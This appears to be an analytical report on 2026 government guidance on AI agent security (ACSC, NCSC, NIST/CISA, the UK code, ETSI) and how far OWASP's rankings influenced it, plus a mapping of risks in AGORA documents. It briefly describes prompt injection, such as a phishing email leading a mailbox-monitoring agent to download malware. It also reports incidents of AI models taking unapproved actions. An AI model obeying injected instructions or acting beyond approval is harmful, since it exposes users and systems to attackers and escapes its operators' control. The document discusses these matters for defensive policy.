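Guidance in 2026 has mostly been about AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance from May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

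In August, the NCSC published interim advice, with formal guidance to follow. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model. For riskier uses, it recommended running agents in isolated environments, blocking network connections by default where possible, and giving agents short-lived credentials. It also said organisations should be able to stop an agent immediately. These measures limit the damage from prompt injection and from an agent's own mistakes.

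US agencies drew the boundary differently in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, excludes actions directed by an adversary from its definition of a control incident, so an agent following instructions injected into a web page would not count.

### Did the catalogues influence the rules?

The UK's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* has the best-documented link to OWASP. According to the code, DSIT commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's LLM list, to write the implementation guide. Government officials reviewed each draft. The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes the OWASP list, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy among its references. The code cites OWASP beside each of its first nine principles and MITRE beside five of them.

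OWASP (2025) describes the guide as part of the UK's submission to ETSI, and Wired-Gov confirms that the European standard EN 304 223 builds on the UK code. DSIT's introduction lists "data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection" as risks specific to AI, and ETSI (2026) listed the same three in the same order when it announced the standard. The UK now plans to update its code to match the standard.

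OWASP's people and publications helped shape official guidance, but its ranking had little visible effect. Although OWASP had already ranked prompt injection first twice when DSIT published the code, DSIT left it out of the examples for threat modelling.

David C does cite the ranking. He mentions near the start of his post that prompt injection is OWASP's number one attack. But he uses this to show that the subject deserves attention, and his argument depends on how LLMs process text, so it would be just as strong if OWASP had ranked prompt injection sixth. (He is less convincing on the older attack. He writes that SQL injection is now rarely seen in websites, although it came second in MITRE's 2025 ranking. His warning that companies may repeat the history of SQL injection, with a decade of breaches before better defaults arrive, doesn't depend on that.)

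Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. The NCSC's August advice came 17 days after OWASP moved excessive agency up to third, and both recommend much the same thing. But Mascellino reports that the NCSC was responding to several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. OWASP and the NCSC could easily have reached the same view independently, since limiting permissions is standard security advice.

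OWASP describes another of its projects, a long guide to AI security called the AI Exchange, as "feeding directly into the AI Act and ISO standards" through a partnership with standards bodies. The guide may well have contributed to technical standards that support the Act, but Article 15 shows no sign of a contribution on prompt injection.

### What governments write about

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's CSET have mapped which AI risks official documents cover, using AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five LLMs with six human reviewers in a pilot on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. The April 2026 update covers more than 1,000 documents, from a snapshot taken on 23 March.

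In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the model rated how well each document covered each of the 24 risk subdomains in MIT's taxonomy. The pilot used a five-point scale. The update uses three points (no, minimal or good coverage) because this proved more reliable, according to a summary by learnbydoingwithsteven.

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
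| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

AI security, the subdomain that includes prompt injection, ranks first. In the pilot it ranked second, behind governance failure. Governance failure's high ranking is doubtful, because the model tended to apply that label wherever a document used broad phrases such as "risk management". The system was also tested on only six documents before it classified a thousand, and the researchers are still working on a proper validation.

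The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks differently, placing power centralisation in the top five and AI security outside it. Governments therefore seem to write little about power centralisation, which these experts consider among the worst risks.

TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* argues that policymakers respond mainly to risks that fit existing security frameworks. It cites a US executive order on early government access to advanced models, issued after reports of a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the Delphi study and runs technology at an AI governance company, told TechTarget that a model could resist every prompt injection and still be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire.

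He is right about that, but TechTarget doesn't separate attacks on AI systems from attacks carried out with AI. The second kind falls under one of the panel's top-scoring risks, so a government that worries about a model's hacking ability agrees with the experts to that extent.

The gap between the mapping and the survey may also be smaller than it looks. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that AGORA leaves out laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights law and securities regulation. A count of documents about AI will therefore miss most of the protection that competition law provides against the concentration of economic power, and that environmental law provides against pollution. General laws also cover security, but prompt injection is specific enough to AI that governments have more reason to write something new about it.

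Most of the documents are American, English-language and federal, and many never took effect. Of those classed as binding law, 44% were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were proposals, according to the same summary. A failed bill that mentions AI security counts as much as a law that companies have to obey. The status labels aren't always current. AGORA collected its copy of the UK code five days after DSIT published it, but Emerging Technology Observatory's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* still labels the code "proposed".

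These documents often address AI security, but that doesn't show that OWASP's ranking influenced them. Lawmakers were regulating computer security long before anyone ranked LLM risks, and a bill can require "appropriate cybersecurity" even if its drafters don't know about prompt injection. The UK code is one AGORA document with a proven link to OWASP. To find others, researchers could search the rest for citations of OWASP and ATLAS, then check whether drafts changed after a new edition came out.
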